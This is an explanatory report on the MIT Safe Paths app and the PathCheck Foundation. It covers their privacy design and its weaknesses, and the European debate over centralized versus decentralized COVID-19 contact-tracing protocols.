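# Ramesh Raskar, PathCheck and privacy-preserving COVID-19 contact tracing

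## What was Safe Paths, and how did it become the PathCheck Foundation?

Safe Paths was an MIT Media Lab project led by Ramesh Raskar, an associate professor at the lab. In March 2020, the project released a phone app, also called Safe Paths, that kept a private log of where its user had been. The team planned for the app to compare that log with the movements of people who had since tested positive for COVID-19, and to warn the user of a match. Within months, the project had moved into a nonprofit, the PathCheck Foundation, whose software several governments adopted.

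### Contact tracing by hand

Contact tracing means finding and advising the people whom an infected person may have infected. The project's white paper, *Apps Gone Rogue* (Raskar, Schunemann and colleagues, 2020), describes the three steps set out by the World Health Organization (WHO). A health worker identifies the people to whom a confirmed patient could have passed the disease, lists and calls them, and then follows up with them. In *Halting COVID-19*, an IEEE Spectrum interview from spring 2020, Raskar explained that most of this work consists of interviews and phone calls covering about the previous two weeks. He thought it worked reasonably well unless the patient had flown, taken a bus or attended a large event. A patient can name a dinner guest but not a stranger who sat nearby, and tracers almost never reach the contacts of the contacts.

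American health departments did this routinely for tuberculosis and syphilis, where they typically had weeks to find a contact. With COVID-19 they had far less time, because people can pass the virus on before they feel ill. Watson, Cicero and colleagues (2020) estimated in *A National Plan to Enable Comprehensive COVID-19 Case Finding and Contact Tracing* that each patient infects two or three people. If each infects three, one case becomes more than 59,000 after ten rounds of infection. Tracers also had no proven treatment to offer the people they called, so controlling the disease depended even more on their cooperation.

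The United States did not have the staff for such an effort. Physician's Weekly reported a pre-pandemic estimate of about 2,200 contact tracers nationwide. Federal money for public health preparedness had fallen by 28% in fifteen years, and public health organizations had lost 50,000 jobs in the 2008 recession. Monitoring nearly 30,000 travelers during the Ebola outbreak of 2014 and 2015 had pushed many health departments to the limit of their capacity, even though the travelers had identified themselves at airports.

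Watson and colleagues asked for $3.6 billion to add 100,000 contact tracers. Wuhan, a city of about 11 million, had 9,000 tracers, and the same rate in the United States would have meant more than 265,000. In April health departments were making do with graduate students, librarians and staff from a city attorney's office, according to a Politico story that KFF Health News excerpted in *Daunting Number Of Health Care Workers Needed To Launch Contact Tracing Program* (2020).

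### What a phone can record

A smartphone can work out its position from GPS satellite signals. An app that saves the position at intervals builds up a location trail, a time-stamped list of where the phone has been. If two people's trails coincide in place and time, they may have met. Safe Paths saved a point every five minutes and kept 28 days of points on the phone, according to *Applying the technology and philosophy of Private Kit to COVID*, the readme file for its code. That is about 8,000 points, which take up less than 100 kilobytes.

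Phones can use Bluetooth, a short-range radio, to record who was near whom without recording where. Each phone broadcasts short codes called tokens and stores those it receives from nearby phones. Singapore's TraceTogether app already used Bluetooth in March 2020. It stored 21 days of records, which the health ministry could use to find a patient's close contacts.

The choice of sensor matters most when few people take part. Kevin Esvelt, an evolutionary engineer at MIT, pointed out in MIT News' *Safe Paths* of 10 April 2020 that a Bluetooth log stays empty unless the other person also has the app. A GPS trail has some use even with a single user, because a patient can go through it with a health worker instead of trying to remember two weeks. GPS has this advantage only in the interview, since an automatic alert requires a second person with their own log, whichever sensor the app uses.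 Safe Paths started with GPS and planned to add Bluetooth. Raskar wrote in *5 Questions with COVID Researchers* that its purpose was to augment manual tracing, not replace it.

### Raskar and split learning

Raskar came to the problem from work on machine learning with private data. The Camera Culture group, which Raskar directs at the Media Lab, had spent several years on split learning, a method for training one model across several data holders without pooling their raw data. The typical case is a small hospital that has too few scans to train a good diagnostic model alone and cannot share them because of privacy law and the limits of its patients' consent.

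*Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) describes how split learning works. A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. The hospital runs its scans through the first few layers, up to a "cut layer", and sends only the resulting numbers to a server. The server runs the remaining layers, compares the prediction with the correct answer and calculates, from the last layer backwards, how each of its layers should change. It then sends the correction at the cut back to the hospital, which uses it to adjust its own layers. The scans never leave the hospital. In this simplest version the server has to know the correct answers, such as which patients have the disease, so the paper also describes a U-shaped version in which the hospital runs the final layers as well.

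The usual alternative is federated learning, in which every participant trains a full copy of the model and shares only the updates. In a test with 100 participants, split learning cut each participant's computing from 29.4 teraflops to about 0.15. But it needed 6 gigabytes of data traffic per participant, twice as much as federated learning, and used less only in the test with 500 participants. Vepakomma and colleagues also reported higher accuracy for split learning. A later comparison on five health datasets, *Split Learning for Distributed Collaborative Training of Deep Learning Models* (2023), found that the two methods were about equally accurate, but that split learning required less computing from participants and was less vulnerable to attempts to reconstruct the original data.

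It is less clear what any of this did for contact tracing in 2020. Raskar told IEEE Spectrum that the team had started working on split learning for COVID-19 about a month earlier, and described it as an encryption method that gave the tool both utility and privacy. MIT News reported that same April that the platform would use it in the future. The MIT News account is more plausible, because split learning is a way to train models, and an app can compare two lists of places and times without a trained model.

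### From a conference in February to an app in April

Sources date the founding to February or March 2020, mostly because they refer to different events. The story begins at a healthcare conference where Raskar heard a forecast that the virus would affect 60% to 70% of the US population within two years. In an anniversary history, PathCheck Foundation (2022) dated the conference to February and wrote that Raskar met Riddhiman Das, Greg Storm and Steve Penrod there. The three worked at TripleBlind, a Kansas City startup for privacy-preserving computation. UMKC, the university where Das had studied, reported in March 2020 that the startup was six months old and had seven members.

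Storm gave a different account in PathCheck Foundation's 2020 interview *Digital Contact Tracing*. Storm said the company had already been working with Raskar "for quite a while", turning the MIT group's research into a product, when Raskar called to ask for help. This account is probably the better one because Storm took part in the events and was speaking within months of them.

Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the app's code repository to 00:48 Universal Time on 1 March, the evening of 29 February in Massachusetts. The TripleBlind team came to MIT in early March. On 12 March a leadership team of eleven, from MIT, Harvard, TripleBlind and two other firms, met at the Media Lab for the first time. Five days later MIT Technology Review's *A new app would say if you've crossed paths with someone* (2020) introduced readers to the app, then called Private Kit: Safe Paths,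 and mentioned that engineers from Facebook and Uber had worked on it in their free time. The white paper followed on 19 March.

Berrey (2020) wrote in *The Renaming Story*, a post on the foundation's website, that all the work began in February, while Raskar dated the app to March in MIT Solve's *Pandemic Resilience*, an application for support. Each date is right for the part of the project it describes. The nonprofit, first called Path Check, Inc., has been tax-exempt since May 2020, according to Holdings' *Path Check Inc*, a profile of the organization.

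Volunteers arrived quickly. The foundation counted more than 100 within three weeks and more than 1,000 after a month, and Berrey put the number at over 1,500 in July. The working core was much smaller. In his application to MIT Solve, Raskar mentioned about 50 full-time volunteers and 20 software engineers.

Harvard, Stanford and the State University of New York at Buffalo contributed expertise to the project, the Mayo Clinic and Massachusetts General Hospital gave clinical advice, and staff of the consulting firm EY volunteered their time. MIT News also listed "mentors from" the WHO and the US Department of Health and Human Services at the time. By March 2022 the foundation was making a larger claim, that it had "partnered with the CDC and WHO" to create the app (the CDC is the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention).

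The first version of Private Kit only logged locations, and MIT Media Lab planned to add matching in the second. In April the nonprofit released COVID Safe Paths, its own app derived from Private Kit, while MIT's app continued in parallel. *PathCheck SafePlaces (GPS) App*, a PathCheck Foundation release log, lists version 0.9.3 on 15 April, 1.0.0 on 24 April and 1.0.1 on 30 April.

### Why open source, and why a nonprofit

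Raskar stated the project's principle to MIT News in April 2020: "user location and contact history should never leave a user's phone without direct consent". The consent condition mattered because Safe Paths depended on diagnosed people agreeing to give their location trails to health officials, which required their trust.

Storm thought that nobody in the United States would use a tracing app that was not really private. Publishing the code was meant to build trust by letting outside experts inspect what the app did with people's data. Raskar told IEEE Spectrum that the tool had no revenue and no advertisements because the team wanted to build a "trusted, impartial, honest broker". A nonprofit could also help states and nations build their own apps, which a research group is poorly placed to do. Das, however, said openly that the project was a chance for TripleBlind to showcase private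 computation, which it hoped to sell.

Anyone can copy open-source code and remove its privacy protections, which was one reason the nonprofit announced new names for itself and its software on 28 June 2020. Berrey explained that someone else had already registered SafePaths as the trademark of a mobile health app, and the team wanted a name it controlled so that it could stop substandard copies from using it. "Inc." also sounded like a company, whereas "Foundation" put the group in line with the Linux, Mozilla and Apache foundations. However, the phone app now had almost the same name as the web tool for health officials, which made the software harder to follow.

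| Name | What it was | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Private Kit: Safe Paths | MIT's prototype phone app | from March 2020 |
| COVID Safe Paths | the nonprofit's phone app | April to June 2020 |
| PathCheck SafePlaces | the same phone app under its new name | from July 2020 |
| Safe Places | the web tool with which health officials redacted and published diagnosed people's locations | from spring 2020 |

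By then the foundation was also building a second, Bluetooth-only app on the interface that Apple and Google had released in May. Apps that used this interface were not allowed to use GPS as well.

### After contact tracing

When vaccines arrived, the foundation turned to proof of vaccination. In February 2021 it announced a standard for certificates that work offline (PathCheck Foundation, *PathCheck and New Context Publish Offline COVID Vaccine Certificate Standard*). The same month, *Paper card-based vs application-based vaccine credentials* (Mahindra, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) compared printed cards with phone apps. Raskar told National Geographic that showing proof should be as simple and unintrusive as showing the CDC's paper vaccination card.

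The technique was a QR code, a square barcode, that contains the vaccination record and a digital signature. The issuer makes the signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has altered the record, without looking the holder up in a database. In July 2021 the foundation released a free app for checking these codes (PathCheck Foundation, *PathCheck Releases Free Covid QR Verifier App for the State of CA*, 2021). In March 2022 PathCheck Foundation (2022) announced that the WHO had chosen it to build a model verifier for the 194 member states to adapt, and said that the app could read codes from 1,153 issuers. By its own count, the foundation has "shipped" more than a billion credentials, a figure that covers those other organizations issued with its code.

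The foundation's revenue fell from about $869,000 in 2021 to about $448,000 in 2022. Its tax return for 2025, signed on 31 March 2026, reported $18,845. Roughly nine tenths of the 2021 revenue came from services and similar receipts, and only about $91,000 from gifts and grants, so "no revenue" described the app but did not describe the organization for long. The 2025 return lists eight volunteers and no employees, and Raskar was still co-chair, unpaid. Net assets were $112,090, a little more than the foundation had spent that year.

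Its purpose has also changed. Peter Choi, a manager of medical innovation at the hospital group Mass General Brigham, became president in March 2025, according to PathCheck Foundation's *Welcoming Peter Choi as the New President!* (2025). A year later, Choi wrote in PathCheck Foundation's *PathCheck stepping into its next phase* that the group had deliberately stopped presenting itself as an open source organization and was investing in "privacy-first AI". On the website, PathCheck Foundation's *Our Story* still promises code "accessible to all".

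The foundation's main project is now OPAL, a system for reserving shelter beds in Rochester, Minnesota. A person without a home enters four details in a form and receives a digital token for a bed that night. The Minnesota Medical Association's *ZVMS Teams Up with Software Designer to Provide Care Coordination* (2024) confirms a partnership with a local medical society. According to PathCheck Foundation's *OPAL*, the pilot period is August 2025 to January 2026, and the foundation plans to add machine learning in the third year to predict demand for beds.

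## How was Safe Paths meant to protect privacy, and would it have done so?

Safe Paths gave strong protection to users who had not tested positive, because their location trails stayed on their own phones. It gave weaker protection to people with a diagnosis, whose trails went to health officials, and the least to the shops and cafés on those trails. The team chose this order. Raskar told IEEE Spectrum that uninfected users would get "the most extreme protection", that there would be "some leakage" about infected people, and that businesses were a lower priority. PathCheck later wrote in a privacy paper on its wiki that it put uninfected users first because they were the largest group and the alerts would work only if many of them installed the app.

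### The alternatives in "Apps Gone Rogue"

*Apps Gone Rogue*, the project's white paper by Raskar and colleagues, explains the reasoning behind the design. It sorts the existing ways of warning people into four approaches.

In broadcasting, a government publishes the places that diagnosed people have visited. South Korea sent these details by text message, Singapore kept a map of its cases, and Nebraska and Iowa used the media and government websites. The government needs no data about anyone else, but anybody can try to work out who the patients are.

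Selective broadcasting sends the information to a limited group, such as the people in one region. The paper's example is Katwarn, a German app for warnings about disasters and terrorist attacks. A sender that chooses recipients by location has to know roughly where they are, unless it sends every message to every phone and the app shows only the local ones.

Unicasting informs only the people who crossed a patient's path. China built a system of this kind. Unicasting finds exposed people well, but the government needs movement data on everyone who might have been exposed. In participatory sharing, diagnosed people publish their own trails without government involvement. They keep control of their data, but it is hard to check whether they are really ill.

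Raskar and colleagues then described the harm each group could suffer. Diagnosed people mainly risked public shaming. South Korea's messages set off rumors about patients' plastic surgery, affairs and visits to prostitutes, and a psychiatrist there said some patients feared blame more than death. Users risked surveillance. Some in China suspected a health app was reporting them to the police, and Google removed an Iranian government app from its store amid similar fears.

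Businesses could lose customers, and fraudsters in South Korea threatened to falsely report that they had visited a shop while ill unless the merchant paid them. People who had never installed an app could also suffer, such as relatives of an identified patient or employees of a shop that customers avoided.

### One case, step by step

Suppose a Safe Paths user spends half an hour in a café and tests positive a few days later. Her phone has saved six location points there.

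An infected user does not have to share her location trail. In *COVID-19 Contact-Tracing Mobile Apps* (2020), a guide for decision makers, the Safe Paths team objected to apps that alerted only people who had agreed in advance to share their data if they became infected. If she consents, her phone sends the trail to the health authority. PathCheck's *Hashing of GPS points* specifies that the trail arrives as exact coordinates and times.

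An official opens it in Safe Places, the web tool, and interviews her, most likely by phone. According to PathCheck, the official uses the map to jog her memory, deletes the points recorded while she was in a car, and identifies private homes with her. She can also have any other point removed, and the authority stores the rest only after she gives final consent.

The authority then combines her points with those of other patients, as PathCheck's *Test Plan* describes, and puts the file on its web server. Other users' phones download the file and compare it with their own logs. The team called this a "pull" model because phones download patients' data without sending healthy users' data to a server. By default, the app alerted the user if at least four of six points within 30 minutes matched. Another customer who sat in the café for the same half hour would therefore get a warning, and the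 authority would not learn who that customer was.

### Which parts were built

The white paper planned the system in three phases.

| Phase | Plan | In the app's releases up to August 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The phone logs its location. With the patient's consent, officials receive the trail, redact it and publish the result. | Yes |
| 2 | The phone compares its own log with the published points and warns the user. | Yes |
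| 3 | Patients share their trails in a protected form and exposed users get a direct warning. No government or other third party can see an individual trail. | No |

PathCheck (2020) announced more consistent exposure alerts in version 1.3 of the app on 1 August, so matching on the phone was in use by then. The last entry in the PathCheck Foundation's release log is version 1.3.1, from the same week. Phase 3 depended on cryptography that the foundation was still researching. *A note on blind contact tracing at scale* (2020) describes it as a multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their data.

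The storage period differed between documents. The white paper proposed keeping trails for as long as a patient could have infected someone, which it put at 14 to 37 days. The guide for decision makers gave the same range as the incubation period, but used 28 days as its example of a storage limit. The code's readme file and PathCheck's privacy paper also gave 28 days. The app's privacy policy, in effect from 23 June, set a rolling period of 14 days (PathCheck, 2020). Once a patient had shared her trail, the health authority's privacy policy applied to the shared copy.

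### The claim about surveillance

The white paper contains a table in which the authors compare Safe Paths, their own product, with the four other approaches. Their rating of Safe Paths is generous. They rate its accuracy in phase 1 as "high" and that of ordinary broadcasting as "limited", although in phase 1 Safe Paths was also a form of broadcasting and could not yet match trails on the phone.

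Legendre, Humbert and colleagues (2020), who worked for armasuisse, the Swiss defense procurement agency, rated Safe Paths much less favorably in *Contact Tracing*. They scored four types of system from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Safe Paths got 2 each for accuracy, privacy and cybersecurity, and had the lowest overall score. Israel's compulsory tracking of mobile phones got 1 for privacy. These scores are also opinions, which the reviewers agreed among themselves, but they had no product of their own in the comparison.

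Raskar and colleagues concluded that Safe Paths "eliminates the risk of government surveillance". This is nearly true for healthy users, whose trails the government never received, but wrong for diagnosed people. Legendre and colleagues pointed out that the first two versions gave the health authority the trails of all infected users who shared them, including sensitive places, so the authority could also see which of these people had met. Redaction hid details from the public but not from the officials who did the redacting.

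In *Assessing Disease Exposure Risk with Location Data*, the team's colleagues Berke, Bakker and others (2020) had proposed a safer design, in which the phone would delete sensitive places before any data left it. The app would infer the user's home from where the phone was overnight, and the user could mark other places. Nobody could then force users to hand over those parts of their location trail. Berke and colleagues also warned that governments can make a voluntary system compulsory once it exists. In Singapore, the law already required people to help health officials map their movements.

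The best defense of Safe Paths is *Just Plain Dumb?* (Ray, 2021). Ray, a law professor who had worked on another tracing app, argued that manual contact tracing already collects the same information. Safe Places was also set up to delete the raw data after redaction, whereas manual tracers keep records under each patient's name. Ray accepted that the police could still try to obtain the trails that people had shared, but thought the added risk was small.

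Ray is right about the kind of information but underestimates the amount. In an interview, a patient mentions the places she remembers and is willing to name. Two weeks of the app's log contain about 4,000 points, including places she would have left out. Whether the raw trail was deleted afterwards depended on each health authority.

### Could the public identify a patient?

In their table, Raskar and colleagues acknowledged "a small chance for public identification" from the redacted trails. Research they cite suggests that the chance is large for an ordinary location trail. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye and colleagues studied the movements of 1.5 million people over 15 months. They found that four points in space and time were enough to single out the trails of 95% of these people, as Wang and Liu report in *Privacy Risk and Preservation For COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps*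 (2020). If you know where a coworker was at four different times, usually only one trail in the data fits, and the rest of that trail shows where else your coworker went.

Safe Places was harder to attack than such a dataset, because the authority published a pool of points without marking which ones belonged to the same person. This helped less when there were few patients. In a rural county with a single case, the pool would be one person's trail. Even in a larger pool, points that follow each other along a street at five-minute intervals are easy to join up, and Berke and colleagues warned that attackers might try to reconstruct trails this way. *A Survey of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* (2020) also lists Safe Paths as vulnerable to linkage attacks, in which someone matches released data with other information about a person.

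That left redaction as the main protection. *PACT* (2020), a paper on a rival approach, notes that the more an official removes, the harder it is to identify the patient, but the less useful the trail becomes. Removing a home probably makes little difference to the trail's usefulness, because the people who live there will usually hear about the infection anyway. The Safe Paths team's guide also mentions workplaces, where a patient may have exposed dozens of people.

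Blurring has the same problem. Raskar told IEEE Spectrum that blurring an infected person's location by a kilometer or so would be acceptable. When PathCheck built the matching, it rejected cells of even 150 meters because they would have caused far too many false alerts.

Some identification was unavoidable. PathCheck warned in its privacy policy that a user who got an alert might remember meeting a particular person at that place and time. The café in the example could hardly remain anonymous. Raskar and colleagues noted that even a square of 100 by 100 meters may point to a single business, and they recommended telling the owner before publishing. PathCheck said that any business could easily be checked by leaving a phone there with the app running and collecting it later to see whether it showed an alert.

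### Faked locations

Legendre and colleagues gave Safe Paths its low score for cybersecurity because GPS positions are easy to fake. An app can give the phone false coordinates, or an attacker with more skill can transmit a false satellite signal. Either way, someone could create a trail through a government office without going there. If the health authority published that trail, everyone who had been in the office at those times would get an alert and might have to quarantine.

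Raskar called such spoofing "pretty straightforward" in the same interview. Yet the white paper rates the risk of fraud in Safe Paths as low, on the grounds that access to the system is controlled. An official had to confirm the diagnosis before publishing anything, which would have stopped a healthy prankster but not an attacker who had the virus or who had given the phone to someone about to test positive, because a positive test does not show that the trail is genuine. The official might have noticed an impossible journey when interviewing the patient, but probably not a plausible fake.

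### Why hashing is not enough

If a health authority publishes exact coordinates, anyone can read them, so phones need a way to compare places without receiving the coordinates. Berke and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on *Apps Gone Rogue*, divided the map into cells and time into short intervals. They then put each combination of cell and interval through a hash function, which turns any input into a code of fixed length. The same input always gives the same code, so two phones that were in the same cell during the same interval will have the same code. There is no practical way to calculate the input from the code.

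PathCheck used rectangles of about 38 by 19 meters (at the equator) and intervals of five minutes. In its worked example, a phone near Buckingham Palace at 12:03 on 14 April 2020 is in the cell "gcpuuz8u" and the interval that starts at 12:00. The cell and the start time together give the code "c9414c55812d796a", and the authority publishes only this code.

The weakness is that there are so few places and times that a computer can hash every combination. A city 20 kilometers square, divided into 10-meter cells, has 4 million cells, and two weeks contain 4,032 five-minute intervals, which makes about 16 billion combinations. After hashing them all, an attacker can look up each published code in the resulting list and find the place and time without reversing the hash function.

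Berke and colleagues knew this. They suggested publishing a file of hashes only as a stopgap until a more secure server was ready, and PathCheck built approximately that stopgap. To make guessing more expensive, it chose scrypt, a hash function that is slow on purpose, and planned to tune it to take about one second on a typical smartphone. PathCheck's privacy paper estimates what an attack would then cost on rented servers:

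| Area and period | Computing time on one server | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square kilometer, 1 day | about 1 hour | $0.12 |
| 10 by 10 kilometers, 14 days | 2 months | $144 |
| A typical US county (3,000 square kilometers), 14 days | 5 years | $4,560 |

An attacker could avoid the five-year wait by renting many servers at once. A newspaper, a private investigator or a hostile government could easily afford any of these sums. PathCheck was still checking the assumptions behind the estimates, and the first implementation used a setting at least 16 times weaker than the one PathCheck expected to use in production. A much slower hash was impractical because, at one second per hash, each user's phone would already spend 22 minutes of processor time a day computing hashes.

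The usual remedy is to add a salt, a random value, to each input, so that an attacker has to start again for every entry. But the phones and the authority had to compute the same hashes independently, so PathCheck used one fixed salt for everyone, the word "salt". An attacker could therefore use one list of hashes against all the patients in an area.

PathCheck admitted that venues were vulnerable but saw no significant risk to patients, because officials had already redacted the patients' data. It expected the leak to be negligible compared with local gossip. That may be true of a single café in a small town, but gossip does not produce a searchable map of a whole county. The conclusion about patients also assumes that redaction works, which the re-identification research gives reason to doubt.

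### Private set intersection

Berke and colleagues' more secure server would use private set intersection, which lets two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the others. In their simplest example, the phone chooses a secret number, *a*, and the server chooses another, *b*. Both do all calculations modulo a large prime number, keeping only the remainder after dividing by it. H(x) is the hash of a place and time in the user's log, and H(y) is one from a patient's trail.

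1. The phone raises each of its hashes to the power *a* and sends the results, H(x)^a, to the server.
2. The server raises them to the power *b* and returns H(x)^(ab).
3. The server also sends the patients' hashes raised to the power *b*, H(y)^b.
4. The phone raises these to the power *a*, which gives H(y)^(ba).

The two powers can be applied in either order, so the results are equal when x and y are the same place and time. The phone can then identify which of its points match, or only count them if the server shuffles its reply in step 2. The server gets no information about the matches.

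This stops an attacker from testing guesses without the server. To check a guess against the patients' entries, the attacker needs it raised to the power *b*, and only the server can do that. The server can therefore limit how many entries each phone checks. A phone with two weeks of points has 4,032 entries to check. Two people can be close together but on different sides of a cell boundary, so with the hexagonal cells that Berke and colleagues suggested, the phone must also check the six neighboring cells for each entry, which brings the total to 28,224. If the server allowed that many entries per exchange, an attacker would need more than 570,000 exchanges to cover the 20-kilometer city.

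The limit does not stop someone from checking a single café for patients' visits, because covering one cell for two weeks takes only 4,032 guesses, which fit into one exchange. The method also does not protect patients from the authority that runs the server, because the authority still holds their hashes and, as Berke and colleagues acknowledged, can try all the combinations itself.

The method also has practical drawbacks. Checking the neighboring cells multiplies the comparisons by seven. The server has to do calculations for every user, whereas a file of hashes only has to be downloaded. Faster versions of the protocol exist, but many of them produce a small number of false matches, which Berke and colleagues feared could cause panic or send the wrong people to scarce medical care. Healthy users' data would also have to leave their phones, although in encrypted form, so the project could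 no longer have promised that it would stay there.

PathCheck was looking at a different technique, fully homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data that stays encrypted. In its design, a phone would have to contact a key server for every comparison, and the server would block anyone who made requests too often. PathCheck was still researching this when it wrote its privacy paper, and the app relied on the published hashes.

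## Should exposure be worked out on a server or on phones, and who decided?

If a server works out who was exposed, the government that runs it may find out who has met whom, whereas if phones do the work, a stranger with a Bluetooth receiver may find out who is ill. European researchers argued over this in April 2020, but Apple and Google settled it for most countries by building a system in which phones do the matching. They also banned location data from every app that used the system.

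### Where the matching happens and what the phone records

People in the debate often confused what a phone records with where exposure is worked out. A phone can record where it has been, or only which other phones were nearby. Either kind of record can be compared with diagnosed people's data on a central server or on each phone.

Two European protocols dominated the argument. The research institutes Inria, in France, and Fraunhofer AISEC, in Germany, developed ROBERT, and France built its StopCovid app on it. Troncoso, Payer and colleagues (2020) described the rival protocol, DP-3T, in *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*.

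| System | What the phone records | Where the matching happens |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Paths | Location | On each phone |
| TraceTogether (Singapore) | Nearby phones | On a server |
| ROBERT | Nearby phones | On a server |
| DP-3T | Nearby phones | On each phone |
| Apple–Google system | Nearby phones | On each phone |

China matched location data centrally, and critics of GPS often assumed that every location app did the same. In the *Joint Statement on Contact Tracing* (19 April 2020), scientists preferred Bluetooth partly "because the GPS data is sent to a centralized location". Safe Paths sent users' GPS data to a central location only if they were diagnosed and shared their trails.

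### Two phones on a train

Suppose two strangers, Alice and Bob, sit side by side on a train for half an hour, and Bob tests positive three days later.

*A Survey of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* sets out how a centralized system like TraceTogether would handle this:

1. Alice registers with her name, phone number, age bracket and postcode. The server sends her phone temporary codes, each valid for about 15 minutes, which only the server can trace back to her. Bob's phone gets its own.
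2. On the train, the phones exchange codes and store them with the time and the signal strength, a rough measure of distance.
3. Bob agrees to share his records, and his phone uploads the codes it has received from others.
4. The server decrypts Alice's code, finds her phone number and estimates how long and how close the contact was. It puts her on a list for a health official.

The authority now knows that Bob met Alice and every other app user who came near him, and when. ROBERT reduces what the authority learns. Its server identifies Alice only by a pseudonym, and her phone regularly checks with the server whether she is at risk. Bob's phone sends the codes one by one through an anonymous channel, so the server cannot link them to each other.

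In the simplest version of DP-3T, nobody registers. Bob's phone picks a random number, the seed, and replaces it every day with its hash:

SK(t) = H(SK(t − 1))

Here SK(t) is the seed for day t and H is a hash function. The phone calculates a list of codes from each day's seed, 96 if it changes code every 15 minutes, and broadcasts them in random order. Alice's phone stores the codes it picks up, with the date and the signal strength.

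When Bob tests positive, the health authority approves an upload. His phone sends the seed for the first day he was contagious, then switches to a new one. Alice's phone downloads the seed, recalculates all of Bob's codes from that day on and finds one it picked up on the train. If the contact was close and long enough, the phone warns her. Nobody can reverse the hash, so the seed reveals nothing about earlier days.

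This server receives nothing about Alice. Its operator can see that someone with a valid authorization uploaded a seed, and the internet address they used. The health authority finds out about Alice only if she calls.

The Apple–Google system works in almost the same way, except that the phone picks a new random key each day instead of hashing the old one. The phone derives 144 codes a day from the key, one for every ten-minute interval. DP-3T described the companies' design as very similar to its own early proposal.

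### What a server could reveal

With central records, epidemiologists could follow the contacts of contacts and look for superspreading, in which one person infects many others. In a decentralized system, as the *Survey* points out, the authority does not know how many people are at risk, so it cannot look for clusters. Troncoso and colleagues replied that Bluetooth contacts do not show who infected whom, and miss infections through surfaces or through air that stays contaminated after someone has left. That is a good reason to interpret the data cautiously, but a health department would still want to know if forty alerts came from one factory.

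Anyone who has the server's secret key can link all the codes that a phone has broadcast. A government with the key and Bluetooth receivers around a city could therefore follow healthy people as well as diagnosed ones. Troncoso and colleagues also warned that the server could assemble a graph of who had met whom, which would grow with every diagnosis. The graph would contain pseudonyms, but people are easy to re-identify from the pattern of their contacts.

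The cryptographer Serge Vaudenay (2020), in *Centralized or Decentralized?*, thought the second warning exaggerated. If ROBERT's anonymous channel works, the server learns only the pseudonyms of people at risk. If a malicious server breaks the channel, it gets the contacts only of people who reported a diagnosis, which he called "scary enough". The DP-3T team considered the channel ineffective. Vaudenay agreed with them that decentralized systems had a clear advantage on tracking.

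Singapore soon provided an example of the risk. The government had said it would use TraceTogether data only for contact tracing, but in January 2021 it told parliament that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations. They could do so without any security breach because they had a general legal power to demand data, which the government had not taken into account when it made its promise. After an outcry, parliament passed a law the following month limiting police use to serious crimes.

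### What phones could reveal

A decentralized system publishes the keys of diagnosed people, and anyone can download them. Vaudenay gave the example of a hotel that puts a Bluetooth receiver at its front desk. The receiver stores the code from each guest's phone at check-in, along with the guest's name. Later the hotel compares its list with the published keys and sees which guests have tested positive. It could sell that information to an insurer. A photographer with a good antenna could do the same to a celebrity, and a surveillance camera with a receiver could link a diagnosis to a face. Nobody would notice, because the attacker only picks up Bluetooth signals and downloads public data.

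Centralized systems make it harder for an attacker to learn which contact was ill. The attacker has to register many accounts and use each for a short time, and the server's operator can look for such accounts. The designers of ROBERT rejected full decentralization because they thought it too vulnerable to malicious users.

Troncoso and colleagues admitted the problem. They argued that friends and coworkers would tell you about their diagnosis anyway, and that you could not name most strangers. That left people who share a routine with you, such as passengers on the same daily bus, as the ones you might identify. The argument holds for a curious individual but not for Vaudenay's hotel, which already has its guests' names. The main protection against the hotel is the law, since secretly collecting health data this way would probably violate European data protection rules.

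A better design can also limit the damage, but it requires phones to download more data. In the simplest version of DP-3T, one seed links all of Bob's codes over his contagious period, so an observer who saw him twice can tell it was the same person. An "unlinkable" version instead publishes a compressed list of separate codes, which takes 2,880 bytes per patient rather than 36. At Germany's peak of 6,294 new cases a day, every phone would have had to download about 17 megabytes daily instead of 0.2. Troncoso and colleagues also proposed a compromise in which the phone changes its seed every two or four hours. Apple and Google's daily key gives weaker protection than this compromise because it links all of Bob's codes from the same day.

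Police can also use data on a phone as evidence, so storing it there does not put it out of the state's reach. In May 2020, Vaudenay gave the example of a Bluetooth sensor that picks up a code during a burglary. In a decentralized system, each phone can recreate its own codes for about two weeks, so the police could inspect suspects' phones for a match. In a centralized system, the phone deletes its codes after using them.

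Vaudenay concluded that neither design protected privacy adequately and that any overall ranking was subjective. A malicious authority could threaten the privacy of every user of a centralized system, whereas decentralized systems put diagnosed people's privacy at risk from anyone. For a system meant for a whole country, the first danger seems worse to me only if one expects governments to change how they use the data, as Singapore's did.

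### How Apple and Google settled it

The dispute began inside PEPP-PT, a European consortium announced on 1 April 2020. The consortium covered both centralized and decentralized systems until the DP-3T team left, complaining of a lack of transparency. The remaining teams published their centralized designs on 18 and 19 April.

The joint statement appeared on the second of those days, with about 300 signatories from more than 25 countries. They wanted governments to reject "without further discussion" any system that could reveal the social graph, and they listed DP-3T and three other decentralized designs as privacy-preserving. Vaudenay objected that published attacks had already shown otherwise. All eight of its press contacts had co-written the DP-3T paper, so the statement was less independent of DP-3T than the number of signatures suggests.

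By then Apple and Google had announced, on 10 April, a joint Bluetooth system for exposure notification, with matching on the phone. Their decision mattered more than any open letter because iPhones restrict what ordinary apps can do with Bluetooth in the background, and a tracing app is of little use if it works only while open on the screen. The companies put most of the new system into the operating system, where it could run all the time. Apps needed the companies' explicit permission to use it, as *A Critique of the Google Apple Exposure Notification (GAEN) Framework* (2020) points out.

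On 4 May the companies published their conditions, which PathCheck's *Project Aurora* summarizes:

- An app could not use GPS data, on the phone or on a server, and nobody could combine its data with location data from another app.
- Only a public health authority, or a contractor working for one, could release an app.
- Each country or state should have only one app, so that users would not be split between several.

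Germany had planned a centralized app but switched to Apple and Google's approach on 26 April. Britain kept its centralized design for longer. In May, Clarke (2020) reported in *Why contact tracing comes with a cyber security price tag* that the app from NHSX, the health service's technology unit, would be ready within weeks. The government abandoned it in June, after a trial on the Isle of Wight in which it often failed to detect iPhones.

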